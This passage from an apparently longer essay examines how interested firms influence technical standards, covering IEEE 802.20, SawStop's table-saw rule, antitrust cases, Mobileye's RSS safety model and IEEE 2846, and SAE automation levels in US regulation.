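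In September 2006 IEEE decided to replace all of the 802.20 group's officers and dissolve its balloting groups. Government Technology's *IEEE-SA Adopts Plan to Move 802.20 Broadband Wireless Standard Forward* reported that participants would also have to identify anyone who had requested, paid for or sponsored their attendance. Under this rule, consultants could no longer present themselves as independent while a company paid for them to attend.

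IEEE had difficulty finding neutral supervisors for the 802.20 group. The executive committee overseeing the group met by telephone in October, and after its members disclosed their interests, only two of those on the call had no apparent conflict. According to the IEEE 802 Executive Committee's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest*, those two then reviewed everyone else. Seven members stepped aside from decisions about 802.20, leaving eleven, including the two reviewers. IEEE told the remaining members to watch for companies dominating the process, either to force a standard through or to deliberately block one.

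Appointing new officers was not enough, and in July 2007 the supervisors switched the group to one vote per organisation. Immediately afterwards, those voting agreed unanimously to send the group's draft to a formal ballot, according to Microwave Journal's *IEEE Modifies Balloting Procedures in IEEE 802.20*. The switch seems to have had the clearest effect, though the mood in the group had already been improving. Some members still disliked it, and in an informal poll in July 2008, six people favoured going back to individual voting, four opposed it and six abstained, according to Canchi (2008), *802.20 straw poll tentative results*. The group finished its standard that year, but hardly anyone used it commercially.

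IEEE's records are stronger evidence of dominance than of the merits of either side's radio design. The board did not find that Qualcomm's proposal was inferior, and the appeal panel declined to consider whether Intel's side had been obstructing. The records do show that one vote per person gives little protection when a company can pay the people who vote. IEEE took more than a year after the suspension to fix this, in a group where the losing side included several well-funded companies, and a small inventor might have given up long before then.

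### SawStop, the interested firm with the safer saw

Table saws are a harder case because the company that wanted the standard would have profited from it and also had the safer product. Stephen Gass, a physicist, patent attorney and amateur woodworker, invented the SawStop system in 1999. It sends a small electrical signal through the blade. When a finger touches the blade, the signal changes and a spring drives an aluminium block into the teeth. The blade stops almost at once and drops below the table. Gass demonstrated the system on hot dogs, which it barely nicked.

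Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* also reports that a stop usually ruins the blade, that fitting a new blade and brake takes about 15 minutes, and that some users had false alarms. Gass first offered to license the invention to the established saw makers. Most thought it too expensive and worried about being sued if it failed, so Gass started SawStop to make saws, and the company eventually led the market in its class. SawStop's own count is more than 10,000 "finger saves", which is not independent evidence, but a saw that stops on contact with skin very likely prevents many injuries.

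SawStop also wanted the government to require this protection on every table saw. In California, Gass gave more than $40,000 to state legislators' campaigns in support of a bill that did not pass. The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) began work on a rule in 2011 and published a proposal in 2017. Under the proposal, a test probe standing in for a finger would approach the spinning blade at one metre per second, and the saw could cut it no deeper than 3.5 millimetres (Federal Register, 2025).

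This was written as a performance requirement and did not mention brakes or electrical signals. But a probe moving at that speed covers 3.5 millimetres in 3.5 thousandths of a second, so a saw had very little time to react, and SawStop owned patents on ways to do it. The German company Bosch built a saw that used airbag technology to drop the blade instead of braking it, but SawStop persuaded the U.S. International Trade Commission to block its import. A performance requirement can therefore have the same effect as a design requirement if one company holds the patents on the designs that pass. (Mobileye's patents raise a similar question about its model for automated driving.) The effect on saws may have weakened over time, as some patents expired and companies such as Altendorf and Felder found other ways to protect fingers, often with cameras and AI.

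Rival manufacturers could also exert influence through UL's voluntary standard for table saws. SawStop proposed that UL require contact detection, but the UL panel declined. The standard instead came to require better blade guards and a riving knife, a plate behind the blade that keeps the wood from pinching it and flying back at the operator. These measures are sensible and cheaper than contact detection, but woodworkers often remove the guards, and lose their protection, to make cuts that the guards obstruct.

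SawStop sued its competitors in 2014, accusing them of boycotting its technology by agreeing among themselves not to license it, and of manipulating the UL standard. The following year a federal appeals court let the boycott claim go ahead but not the claims about UL, because SawStop had not shown how UL's decisions kept its saws off the market. The boycott claim later failed because SawStop had sued too late. SawStop therefore got no legal remedy for the conventional saw makers' success in UL's committee.

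In public, the manufacturers argued mainly about price. The Power Tool Institute, their trade group, said that a federal rule would make basic saws too expensive for most consumers. Inside the government, the SBA Office of Advocacy sided with small firms, calling the commission's analysis of the rule's effect on them deficient in *Advocacy Comments on CPSC's Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024). But blade contact sent roughly 30,000 Americans a year to emergency rooms, and in 2017 the commission estimated that the rule's benefits would exceed its costs by at least $600 million a year.

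Much of the disagreement was about who would get the money. Suppose, using invented figures, that the rule had forced rivals to pay SawStop a $30 royalty on each of 500,000 saws a year. They would have paid SawStop $15 million a year, on top of the cost of redesigning their saws. A clause requiring a useless tilt switch only raises rivals' costs, but a royalty also pays the firm that wrote it. The rule would prevent the same number of people from losing fingers with or without the royalty, so the obvious answer was to keep the safety requirement and drop the royalty.

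SawStop eventually offered something close to this. In February 2024 it agreed to share one remaining key patent if the commission adopted the rule SawStop wanted. This was a serious concession, but it was conditional, covered only one patent and came about a quarter of a century after the invention. If a standards body had asked for free or capped licences at the start, the manufacturers would have lost one of their better arguments, though they would still have had to pay for the new parts.

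The commission dropped the proposal in August 2025. In its *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025), it said that it would not pass rules that "hand unfair market advantages to foreign competitors". SawStop operates in Oregon, but by then it belonged to a German group. Consumer advocates condemned the decision as "politics and cruelty", according to ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws, off-road vehicles*. The formal withdrawal took effect on 29 September 2025, and the commission would have to publish a new proposal to revive the idea. It is unlikely to do so soon, since it was still removing old rules this September under the same acting chairman, Peter Feldman (CPSC, 2026).

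Feldman had reason to ask who would profit. But the test for the heaters was whether a biased clause kept an equally safe product off the market, and ordinary saws were more dangerous than saws with the protection. They were also cheaper, so the question was whether the protection was worth the price.

### How American courts judge private standards

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Judges condemn some agreements, such as price fixing among competitors, without considering any justification. They assess most others under the rule of reason, which means weighing the actual effects on competition. A safety standard is hard to classify because the product that competitors agree to exclude may really be dangerous.

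The Supreme Court was at first suspicious of industry standards bodies. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a gas burner manufacturer alleged that the American Gas Association had twice refused its burner a seal of approval and that gas utilities would not supply gas for burners without one. The company also alleged that the association's tests were not objective and that competing manufacturers influenced them. The lower courts dismissed the case because the company had not shown harm to the public. The Supreme Court reinstated it in a short opinion that treated the alleged refusal to supply gas as a boycott, which courts then usually condemned outright.

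The decision was narrow. The Court took the company's allegations as true because there had been no trial, and it did not find that anyone had rigged a test. The utilities' alleged refusal to supply gas was also worse than a refusal to certify, because a burner is useless without gas but might still find some buyers without a seal.

Judges deferred more to standards bodies as they saw more of these cases. In *Eliason v. National Sanitation Foundation* (1980), a manufacturer sued a private body that tested and approved food-service equipment. A federal appeals court applied the rule of reason and ruled against the manufacturer. To win, the manufacturer had to show that the foundation discriminated against it in favor of its competitors, or that the foundation's conduct as a whole was plainly anticompetitive and unreasonable. It could not win just by showing that it had failed a test its competitors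 also had to pass.

Under the rule of reason as courts now apply it, the excluded firm must first show substantial harm to competition in the market. The defendants can then offer a justification, such as fewer fires. If they do, the excluded firm must show that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit with less harm to competition. A challenger to the steel companies' vote could have pointed to the three-storey limit as a less harmful alternative. In most cases, though, the excluded firm needs a lot of evidence before it reaches this last step.

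Congress leaned in the same direction. A 2004 law guarantees standards bodies the rule of reason when they develop standards through an open and balanced process with a right of appeal, and it spares them triple damages if they notify the authorities of their work. This goes some way towards meeting Justice Powell's worry about ASME. The law does not protect the companies on the committee, so a firm that packs a meeting remains exposed. (AI developers face a related question when they want to agree on safety measures.)

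The cases point to several safeguards that can help protect a standards body from lawsuits, though no court has published a checklist that guarantees protection. IEEE's experience adds others that courts have considered less often.

| What went wrong, or allegedly did | Safeguard | Case |
|---|---|---|
| An official helped write a question, then answered it alone | People without a stake review interpretations, and the body publishes them | *Hydrolevel* |
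| Companies paid for new members just before a vote | Limits on late or sponsored voters | *Allied Tube* |
| Consultants did not fully disclose who paid them | Disclosure of every sponsor, and one vote per organisation | 802.20 |
| Members voted on changes they had not had time to read | Advance notice, and an appeal to people outside the group | 802.20 |
| Competitors influenced tests that had no objective basis | Published criteria that apply equally to every applicant | *Radiant Burners* |

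Nearly all of these concern procedure, which judges understand better than engineering. In *Hydrolevel* the Court said it was not dealing with a good-faith interpretation "reasonably supported by health or safety considerations". That leaves a standards body considerable freedom to make good-faith mistakes. This makes sense because a committee of engineers is better able than a judge to set technical requirements such as temperature limits.

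Some government agencies require less disclosure. A few days after the commission abandoned the table-saw rule, it withdrew a proposal that would have required some people who appeared before it to reveal their interests, according to CPSC's *Disclosure of Interests in Commission Proceedings* (2025). The *Noerr* doctrine also normally protects a company from antitrust liability when it lobbies an agency for a rule that would ruin its competitors. If the steel companies had persuaded a state legislature to ban plastic conduit, Carlon would probably have had no case, even if it had lost just as many sales.

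These disputes can't be used to estimate how often firms misuse standards, because lawsuits arise mostly where an excluded firm had both money and evidence. The rarity of such cases doesn't prove that abuse is rare, since a rival may never learn why a customer went elsewhere, and even ASME's own investigators missed what James had done.

The law is weakest against a committee that acts fairly and in good faith. The makers of tilt-switch heaters might publish their draft, disclose their employers, answer every objection from the maker of the cool heater, and then vote nineteen to one to require a switch because they sincerely believe that switches are safer. A court would probably defer to them, and the maker of the cool heater would have to go back to the committee with better test results.

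## Mobileye's driving-safety model and the IEEE 2846 standard

In 2017 Mobileye, an Intel subsidiary that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, published a mathematical model of safe driving and offered it to the industry as the starting point for a common standard. In December 2019 Intel announced that IEEE would write such a standard, in a group chaired by an Intel engineer. Intel stated openly that it would bring its own model to the committee, whereas McDonnell & Miller had hidden its part in the boiler letter. IEEE has published enough of the group's papers to show what the committee kept and dropped.

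### Five rules and a safe distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) named the model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They argued that road testing alone could not show that a self-driving car was safe enough. They estimated that human driving carries about a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident per hour, and expected the public to demand that machines do a thousand times better. Demonstrating that would take about a billion hours on the road, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour, and a company would have to start again whenever it changed its planning software. The argument was reasonable, but it also devalued the evidence of any competitor that had driven more test miles than Mobileye.

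RSS instead defines careful driving mathematically, so that engineers can prove that a car's decisions meet the definition. It does not promise that the car will never be in a collision, since a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from hitting it. The aim is that the car never causes a collision and leaves room for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues based this on the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others. They summed it up in five rules, which in plain words are:

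1. Do not run into the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly on other cars.
3. Wait for others to give you right of way, and never force it.
4. Take care where you cannot see well.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

A computer needs numbers to follow these rules. For the first one, RSS defines a safe distance from the car in front. If the gap is shorter, the situation counts as dangerous and the following car must make a "proper response". On a single-lane road, it may take any action during its response time as long as it does not accelerate faster than a set limit. It must then brake at a set minimum rate or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and it must not set off again while the situation is dangerous.

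The safe distance is the shortest gap at which this response prevents a collision in the worst case:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ (2b) − u² ÷ (2B)

Here d is the gap between the two cars, v is the speed of the following car, u is the speed of the car in front, and ρ (rho) is the following car's response time. The most the following car might accelerate during that time is a, and the least it will brake afterwards is b. B is the hardest braking expected from the car in front. The first two terms give the distance the following car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the braking distance of the car in front. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

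Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a at 2 m/s², b at 4 m/s² and B at 8 m/s². With a response time of 0.5 seconds, the following car covers 15.25 metres before it brakes, by which time it is doing 31 metres per second. It then needs about 120 metres to stop, while the car in front stops in about 56. The safe distance is therefore about 79 metres. Other assumptions give very different answers:

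| Response time (ρ) | Own minimum braking (b) | Lead car's hardest braking (B) | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 79 m |
| 1.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 127 m |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 39 m |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 90 m |

One extra second of response time adds 48 metres to the safe following distance. If every car were five metres long and kept exactly the safe distance, a lane could carry about 1,280 cars an hour at the shorter gap but only about 820 at the longer one. Human drivers would also keep moving into the 127-metre gap, and each time the automated car would have to brake and fall back. A robotaxi company would lose customers to a competitor whose cars did not do this.

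A car that takes 1.5 seconds to respond needs more room, and at 127 metres it is as safe as its quicker-responding rival at 79, so the longer gap is not in itself unfair. But somebody has to decide which response time applies to each car. If a regulator assigned 1.5 seconds to everyone, a company that had paid for faster hardware would not be allowed a shorter gap. If companies could claim a shorter time only by submitting a mathematical analysis of their software, a company whose neural network was hard to analyse that way might be assigned 1.5 seconds even though its car responded in 0.5.

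Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set these values, partly because a car cannot determine how hard the one in front can brake. If B, the assumed limit on the front car's braking, were infinite, the car behind would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary. They added that regulators could allow a robotic car a shorter response time and harder braking than a human driver. This is sensible, but it would also benefit companies that sell robotic drivers.

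### A checking layer around the planner

Much of a self-driving car's software consists of neural networks, which are hard to inspect. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes how RSS can help with this problem in a simplex architecture. A complicated planner drives the car most of the time, while a simple module keeps checking the safe distance. If the gap becomes too short, the module hands control to an equally simple backup, which carries out the proper response. The module returns control to the planner once the gap is comfortably safe. Engineers then need a proof only for the simple parts. Mobileye had this kind of use in mind, and its later paper *Vision Zero* (2019) describes RSS as originally a "safety seal" on a self-driving car's decisions.

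The paper that introduced RSS also contained Mobileye's design for a system that would comply with it. The company had fitted the rules to a method that needs little computation, in which the computer works out a limit on acceleration for each nearby car separately and then obeys the strictest one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warned that even a small change to the rules could stop this method from working. If a car also had to speed up when another car approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time, and the computer would need to consider all the vehicles together. Choosing rules that a computer can check quickly is good engineering, but a company with a different method of calculation might have chosen different rules.

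Mobileye and Intel called RSS "technology-neutral", meaning, according to Intel's *IEEE to Define a Formal Model for Safe Automated Vehicle Decision-Making* (2019), that anybody can apply it. The description has some merit, because RSS does not require a particular sensor, chip or planner, and an inspector can use it from outside the car. Jack Weast, the Intel engineer who chaired the IEEE group, showed how in a July 2020 presentation (Weast, in *Metrics and Assumptions in Safety Assurance*). One proposed measure would use RSS as a performance requirement by comparing a car's actual distances from other road users with the RSS distances and counting the violations that the car itself caused.

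Even a rule that anybody can apply may cost some companies much more than others. A company whose software already estimates the position and speed of every nearby car can add an RSS check fairly easily. Another company might train a single neural network to turn camera images directly into steering and braking. Its software may never produce those estimates in a usable form, so the company would have to build a second system to supply them. That expense is justified if the second system catches dangerous decisions, but wasted if the network drives just as safely without it.

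### Nvidia's rival model

In March 2019 the chipmaker Nvidia, which also sells computers and software for self-driving cars, published a competing model. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gave every road user a "safety procedure", which for a car usually means braking firmly while following the road. The model then works out all the space the car might occupy over the next few seconds, whether it brakes as gently as the procedure allows or as hard as it can. Nvidia called this space the car's claimed set. Before two claimed sets overlap, both road users must apply their safety procedures or do something that helps at least as much.

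For one car following another, the two models give much the same result. With the braking figures used above, the claimed sets in Nvidia's model touch at a gap of about 56 metres. Nvidia left reaction time out of this basic calculation and expected each company to add a margin for its own system's reaction time. Under the same assumption about acceleration, a reaction time of half a second adds about 23 metres, which brings the total back to 79. Nistér and colleagues argued that a standard should regulate when a car starts to brake or steer, which an outsider can observe, and let each company account for its own delays.

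The models differ more when a car has to squeeze into a queue of slow traffic. RSS measures distance along the road and distance to the side separately, and *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that a situation counts as dangerous only if both are too short. Nistér and colleagues objected that any method with separate distances would forbid a car to edge diagonally into a crowded lane, because the merging car would be partly in another car's path before it had cleared that car lengthwise. They did not name RSS in that passage, but their description fits it. A standard that copied the separate distances could therefore have forbidden a slow merge that Nvidia's model classed as safe.

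Nvidia also presented its model as a layer that could sit on top of any driving software. *Planning Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ng and Fenton, 2019) called it an "independent supervisor" of the main planner. Mobileye and Nvidia were therefore competing over which rule-based checker to use, and neither had much reason to ask whether a car needed one.

Mobileye responded within days with *Innovation Requires Originality* (2019), in which its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, called the Safety Force Field "a close replica" of RSS with new names. Nvidia's "safety procedure" corresponded to Mobileye's proper response, and its "critical moment" to Mobileye's danger threshold. Shashua said Nvidia had approached Mobileye about working together in 2018 and then backed out. He also complained that Nvidia had not properly specified its safety procedure, which made the model hard to evaluate.

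Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered the next day at a conference in Tel Aviv. According to *Nvidia and Mobileye Have the Same Goal, Different Approaches, Says Nvidia CEO* (Baumer, 2019), Huang said that Shashua was "wrong in this matter". He said that both companies used mathematics to avoid accidents but had different methods, and that the industry should encourage innovation.

The models are similar, but some of the similarities would probably have appeared anyway, because anyone who calculates a safe following distance needs a reaction time, the speeds of both cars and an assumption about how hard each will brake. Nvidia's introduction dates its underlying technical paper to 2017, the year Mobileye published RSS. If that date is right, Nvidia had a model before the talks in 2018, though a year in a reference list doesn't prove much about who came up with which ideas. The models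 do differ in how they treat merging.

Shashua also wrote in his article that the safety of automated vehicles "should not be proprietary", but he ended by noting that Mobileye had obtained intellectual property rights to protect its investment in RSS. A company can publish its mathematics and still charge others for using it. If a standard had required RSS, competitors might have faced the same problem that SawStop's patents created for other saw makers.

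### What the IEEE committee kept

In its launch announcement, Intel said the standard would set out a "formal rules-based mathematical model" for an automated car's decisions, along with a test method and tools for checking whether a car complied. Weast, who was also Mobileye's vice-president for automated vehicle standards, would lead the group, and Intel would contribute RSS as the starting point. Intel hoped for a first version within a year. The trade press read this as good news for Mobileye, and Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS* suggested the standard might "vindicate" RSS after the quarrel with Nvidia.

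The group first met on 30 January 2020 at an Intel campus in San Jose. Weast chaired the meeting, and another Intel employee took the minutes. The meeting's agenda, published by IEEE (2020), listed RSS, the Safety Force Field and Rulebook, a model from the self-driving company nuTonomy. Intel and Nvidia both disclosed patents or patent applications on their models and promised to send IEEE letters of assurance, in which patent holders state whether and how they will license any patents a standard requires.

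The minutes of that meeting, also from IEEE (2020), record an unattributed proposal that the members first agree on reasonable assumptions "outside the context of any specific formal model", since nearly all the models needed them. Weast took on the job of narrowing the project's scope with four people from other organisations, including Uber, which was then developing its own self-driving cars, and the robotaxi company Waymo, which had not yet decided whether to join.

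By mid-2020 the group had elected Qi Hommes of Waymo as vice-chair and Kevin Gay of Uber as secretary. It had also asked IEEE to approve a different project. According to IEEE's status report for March to June 2020, the standard would now describe a minimum set of assumptions, ways to check conformance and one example model. In his July presentation, Weast counted more than 25 member organisations and listed RSS, the Safety Force Field and Rulebook among their contributions.

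The final standard, IEEE 2846, also left out the single example model. IEEE's board approved the standard on 24 March 2022, and IEEE published it on 22 April (IEEE, 2022). A separate paper in February 2023 showed how three safety models could use the standard's assumptions.

| | What Intel announced in 2019 | What IEEE published in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | How the automated car makes decisions | What the automated car should assume about other road users |
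| Role of RSS | Starting point | One of several contributed models |
| Checking | A test method and tools to assess conformance | Suggested methods, with no pass or fail criteria |
| Numerical limits | Local governments could adjust the model | None, so regulators or companies must supply them |

According to IEEE's (2022) overview of the final draft, the binding part describes common situations, such as following another car or approaching a junction where a parked bus hides pedestrians. For each situation, it lists the movements of other road users that a company must consider when it develops a safety model. A company whose car follows another must assume some upper limit on how hard the lead car will brake (B in the RSS formula). IEEE does not set that limit, and the binding text has no requirements for the automated car's own response time or braking.

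An assumption counts as "reasonably foreseeable" if the behaviour it describes is technically possible and happens at a credible or measurable rate. That leaves a lot to judgement. Two companies might both consider a pedestrian's speed, but one might plan for a pedestrian who runs out from behind a bus at four metres per second and the other for one who walks out at 1.5.

Weast left the chair in 2022 for a new position at Intel, and IEEE's *June 2022 Status Report* (2022) listed Francesca Favaro of Waymo as acting chair. By January 2023, Gay of Uber was chair, Favaro was vice-chair, and the secretary came from Zoox, another robotaxi company, according to IEEE's *Overview of 2023 Projects* (2023). The group later wrote an amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, which adds lane changes and more kinds of road user. Like the original standard, the amendment does not set rules for the automated car's own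 behaviour.

IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026) lists eight voting members: Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Qualcomm, Nvidia, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. Mobileye and Intel are not on the list, but either could be among the four non-voting companies, which IEEE does not name. Nvidia, whose model Mobileye had called an inferior copy, still has a vote. Favaro is chair again, on an interim basis.

### How much of RSS survived

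This history can be read as the committee diluting Mobileye's design until little remained. Intel chaired the group, hosted its first meeting and had the best-known model, yet it could not get that model into the binding text. Members were organisations, so Intel had only one vote, and by 2022 there were about 30 members, according to Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*. They included Nvidia and Waymo, which had the engineers to spot a favourable clause and the money to attend every meeting, both of which the maker of the cool heater would have lacked.

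Weast helped to redraw the scope and then promoted the result, so the change was not simply a defeat for Intel. He may have preferred a modest standard with wide support to an ambitious one that competitors would fight. The change probably also made the patents less important, because a patent on how a car calculates and carries out its response matters much less when companies only have to state what they assume about other people's driving.

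The other reading is that Mobileye failed to get its text adopted but still decided how the industry discussed safety. The standard's assumptions about a car driving behind the automated one include its response time, maximum acceleration and minimum braking, the same three quantities RSS uses for the following car. An optional section lists features that safety models have in common, including "proper responses", and gives the example of a trajectory planner with a separate monitor to check it. All the models the group reviewed in 2020 used formal methods, meaning mathematical specification and proof. IEEE conceded in its status report for July to December 2020 that the list of features might look different for machine-learning models.

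The matching quantities are weak evidence, since they come from the physics of braking and Nvidia used similar ones. The choice of models is stronger evidence. A committee that compares three rule-based models and lists what they share is likely to conclude that a good safety model consists of rules. A company that relied on a neural network and a very large number of test miles would have found little support for its approach in that list. But the list is optional, and IEEE's definition of a safety model is broad enough to cover a driving policy or a checker that runs outside the car, so such a company could comply without rebuilding its software.

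On balance, the first reading describes the standard better. The second explains where the standard's vocabulary came from, but that vocabulary has not kept any company's car off the road. The standard sets no test that a rival's equally safe car could fail, and it mainly requires the carmaker to document some assumptions. If Intel had expected the standard to give Mobileye a lasting advantage, both companies would have had good reason to keep a vote on the committee, though companies also leave committees for more mundane reasons.

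When the committee removed the rules that might have favoured Mobileye, it also removed most of what would have protected the public. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) points out that IEEE 2846 does not specify how the automated car should behave or how to assess conformity. The standard also does not guarantee that two conforming cars will be safe around each other. RSS did offer such a guarantee, since nobody would crash if everyone followed its rules and its assumptions held.

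The standard can still help an engineer who has overlooked a hazard, such as a pedestrian behind a bus. But the commercially important decisions are now about the numerical limits. In April 2025 the group published a guide, IEEE 3321, on how to choose and validate them. A Waymo employee led the task force that drafted it, according to IEEE's *February 2024 Status Report* (2024). If companies come to rely on methods that need very large amounts of driving data, Waymo will have an advantage over a start-up. Outsiders can do some of this work, though. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023), a study with funding from the Austrian government and several companies, used traffic data to derive limits for four of the standard's situations.

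### Engineers' objections and regulators' choices

Mobileye's critics have mostly accepted the algebra but questioned whether the model's assumptions hold on real roads. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) found that changing conditions and uncertain measurements make it hard to guarantee safety without making the car too cautious to be useful. A situation can become unsafe even when every car is following the rules. Suppose the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² on dry road just as the car behind reaches a slippery stretch where it can brake at only 2 m/s². In the earlier example, with a response time of half a second, the safe distance rises from 79 metres to about 199, so a car that was following at the correct distance is now far too close.

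A company could avoid this by always assuming the worst, but its car would then be a nuisance. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), which defends RSS, says that assuming every car ahead can brake as hard as a racing car would lead to "extremely long following distances". Researchers have since tried to make RSS less cautious and to extend it to pedestrians and blind corners, according to the review in *eRSS-RAMP* (2024).

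*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objected that Mobileye had written its original rules as equations but not in formal logic, so nobody could work out everything that followed from them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) partly answered this with a computer-checked proof that the rule for following another car prevents collisions. The proof does not cover sideways movement, the part of the model Nvidia had criticised. It also holds only if the model's assumptions are true, and it does not rule out a collision when a car's camera misjudges the distance. IEEE 2846 excludes errors of perception and prediction from its scope.

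RSS spread further through software and industry agreements than through law. The Chinese technology company Baidu and the parts supplier Valeo adopted it, researchers released a free software library for it, and the industry guide *Safety First for Automated Driving* built on it, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Intel and Auto Industry Leaders Publish New Automated Driving Safety Framework*. Tom's Hardware reported in 2019 that China's transport ministry would use RSS as the framework for a coming safety standard. In March of that year, Shashua claimed only that a Chinese body for intelligent transport had approved a work group to standardise RSS.

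Weast also lobbied for the IEEE project in Washington. In a 2021 Nextgov article, *Autonomous Vehicle Standards Don’t Have to Reinvent the Wheel*, he urged the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American car-safety regulator, to follow the approach "already taken by experts" in the IEEE group. The article listed his positions at Intel and Mobileye but did not mention that he chaired the group. By the time of publication, the group had presented the standard to the agency, to the United Nations body that writes vehicle regulations and to Chinese officials. No regulator seems to have made RSS or IEEE 2846 compulsory.

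IEEE's overview found two regulations that already contained numerical assumptions of this kind in January 2022. A United Nations rule for automatic lane-keeping treats any braking demand above 5 m/s² by the automated system as an emergency manoeuvre. This implies a limit for normal braking, but the rule sets no limit for the car in front. Germany's rule does, letting an automated car assume that vehicles ahead will brake at no more than 10 m/s².

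In the IEEE SA interview *Driving Responsible Advancement of Automated Vehicles*, Weast said the next step was for regulators to choose such values, much as they choose speed limits. Germany's figure would lengthen the safe distance in the first example from 79 metres to 90. A company that wants a shorter gap would have to persuade the German government to lower the figure, and its competitors would have no vote.

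## Automation levels, safety cases and sensor rules for automated vehicles

Germany's braking limit applies only to automated cars, so applying it requires a definition of an automated car. Lawmakers often rely on SAE J3016, a set of definitions from SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers. It sorts driving systems into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the car does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop without help, though it may work only in one city or in good weather. A Level 5 car can drive anywhere a typical human can.

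### Levels that depend on the manufacturer's intent

SAE International adapted its levels of driving automation from those of a German government research institute and first published them in 2014. A joint SAE and ISO group wrote the current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE's experts take part as individuals, as in IEEE's individual method. One of the group's guiding principles was consistency with current industry practice.

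J3016 "imposes no requirements", and its drafters warned against calling a system unsafe because it falls short of a level. But they also intended it to help define which vehicles a law covers. The New Jersey Legislature's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate, No. 1677* (2026), a bill to allow trials of driverless cars, covers only vehicles at Level 4 or 5 "as defined in SAE J3016". If it became law, that definition would determine which companies have to comply.

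A system's level depends on what its manufacturer designed it to do, and poor performance does not automatically change it. SAE International gives a good reason for this: no practical set of tests could establish the level conclusively. A car may drive 1,000 miles without help and still need a driver for the next mile. The *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report*, which J3016 cites, also concluded that classifying a system correctly requires the manufacturer's description of its proper use.

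Suppose two robotaxi companies run identical software and each puts an employee in the driver's seat. One tells the employee to watch the road and calls its system Level 2. The other says the employee is there only until testing ends and calls its system Level 4. The cars are equally safe, but only the second company has to follow the rules for automated vehicles.

Streetsblog USA's opinion article *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021) called this the "level two loophole" and accused the car industry of writing J3016 with enough wiggle room to game it. The accusation is only partly fair, because J3016 expressly keeps a system designed for Level 4 at Level 4 even when a test driver supervises it. But to apply that rule, a regulator would have to show that the company intended something other than what it declared.

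Companies also had a stake in how the 2021 edition treated remote staff. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the SAE committee, gave an example in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). A driverless car gets stuck behind a double-parked vehicle and calls its control centre. The car is at Level 3 if somebody there steers it around the obstacle with a joystick, and at Level 4 if that person only sends instructions and the car steers itself. Wendling said this was among the hardest issues the group faced and was particularly important to companies running driverless cars in cities. The distinction makes engineering sense, because a car under joystick control depends much more on its radio link. But under New Jersey's definition, it could also decide whether a fleet qualifies for the trials.

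Wendling expected lawsuits and competitors to deter companies from exaggerating. Those pressures discourage a company from claiming Level 3 for a Level 2 system, but some companies have more to gain from claiming the lower level.

### Tesla's ride service in California

Tesla runs a ride service in California in which human drivers use its Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In August 2025, the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi-like services, opened a proceeding on its rules for automated services. Waymo asked the commission to make Level 2 services file the same quarterly reports as automated services with a driver on board. The reports cover trip times, locations, miles travelled and details of incidents.

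Tesla (2025) objected that this would "conflate distinct technologies" and burden the commission with data of little value. It quoted Waymo's statement that a Level 2 car still needs a human to supervise it. It also argued that the commission could request data on particular trips, and that federal regulators already collected reports of serious crashes. Tesla did accept driver training and notices to passengers. Tesla (2026) later agreed with the ride company Lyft that Level 2 vehicles should stay outside the commission's programme for automated vehicles. The same filing described Tesla's service in Austin, Texas, as autonomous.

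California's vehicle code excludes systems that cannot drive without a human controlling or monitoring them, and a state official confirmed that the reporting rules did not apply to Tesla's service, according to EVXL's *Tesla's California "Robotaxi" Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026). Waymo and Zoox must report. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), one commissioner's September proposal, dealt with matters such as permits and airports, but its list of issues did not include Level 2 reporting.

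Each company argued for the rule that suited it. Waymo's proposal would have imposed on Tesla a burden that Waymo already bore. Tesla cited its own figure that drivers using its system are seven times less likely to have an accident, but that figure covers supervised driving in general. The reports Tesla opposed would have helped the commission check how safe Tesla's paid rides were. A simple remedy would be to require the same incident reports from every paid ride service that uses driving automation, whatever its level. The commission would then not need to work out what Tesla intended.

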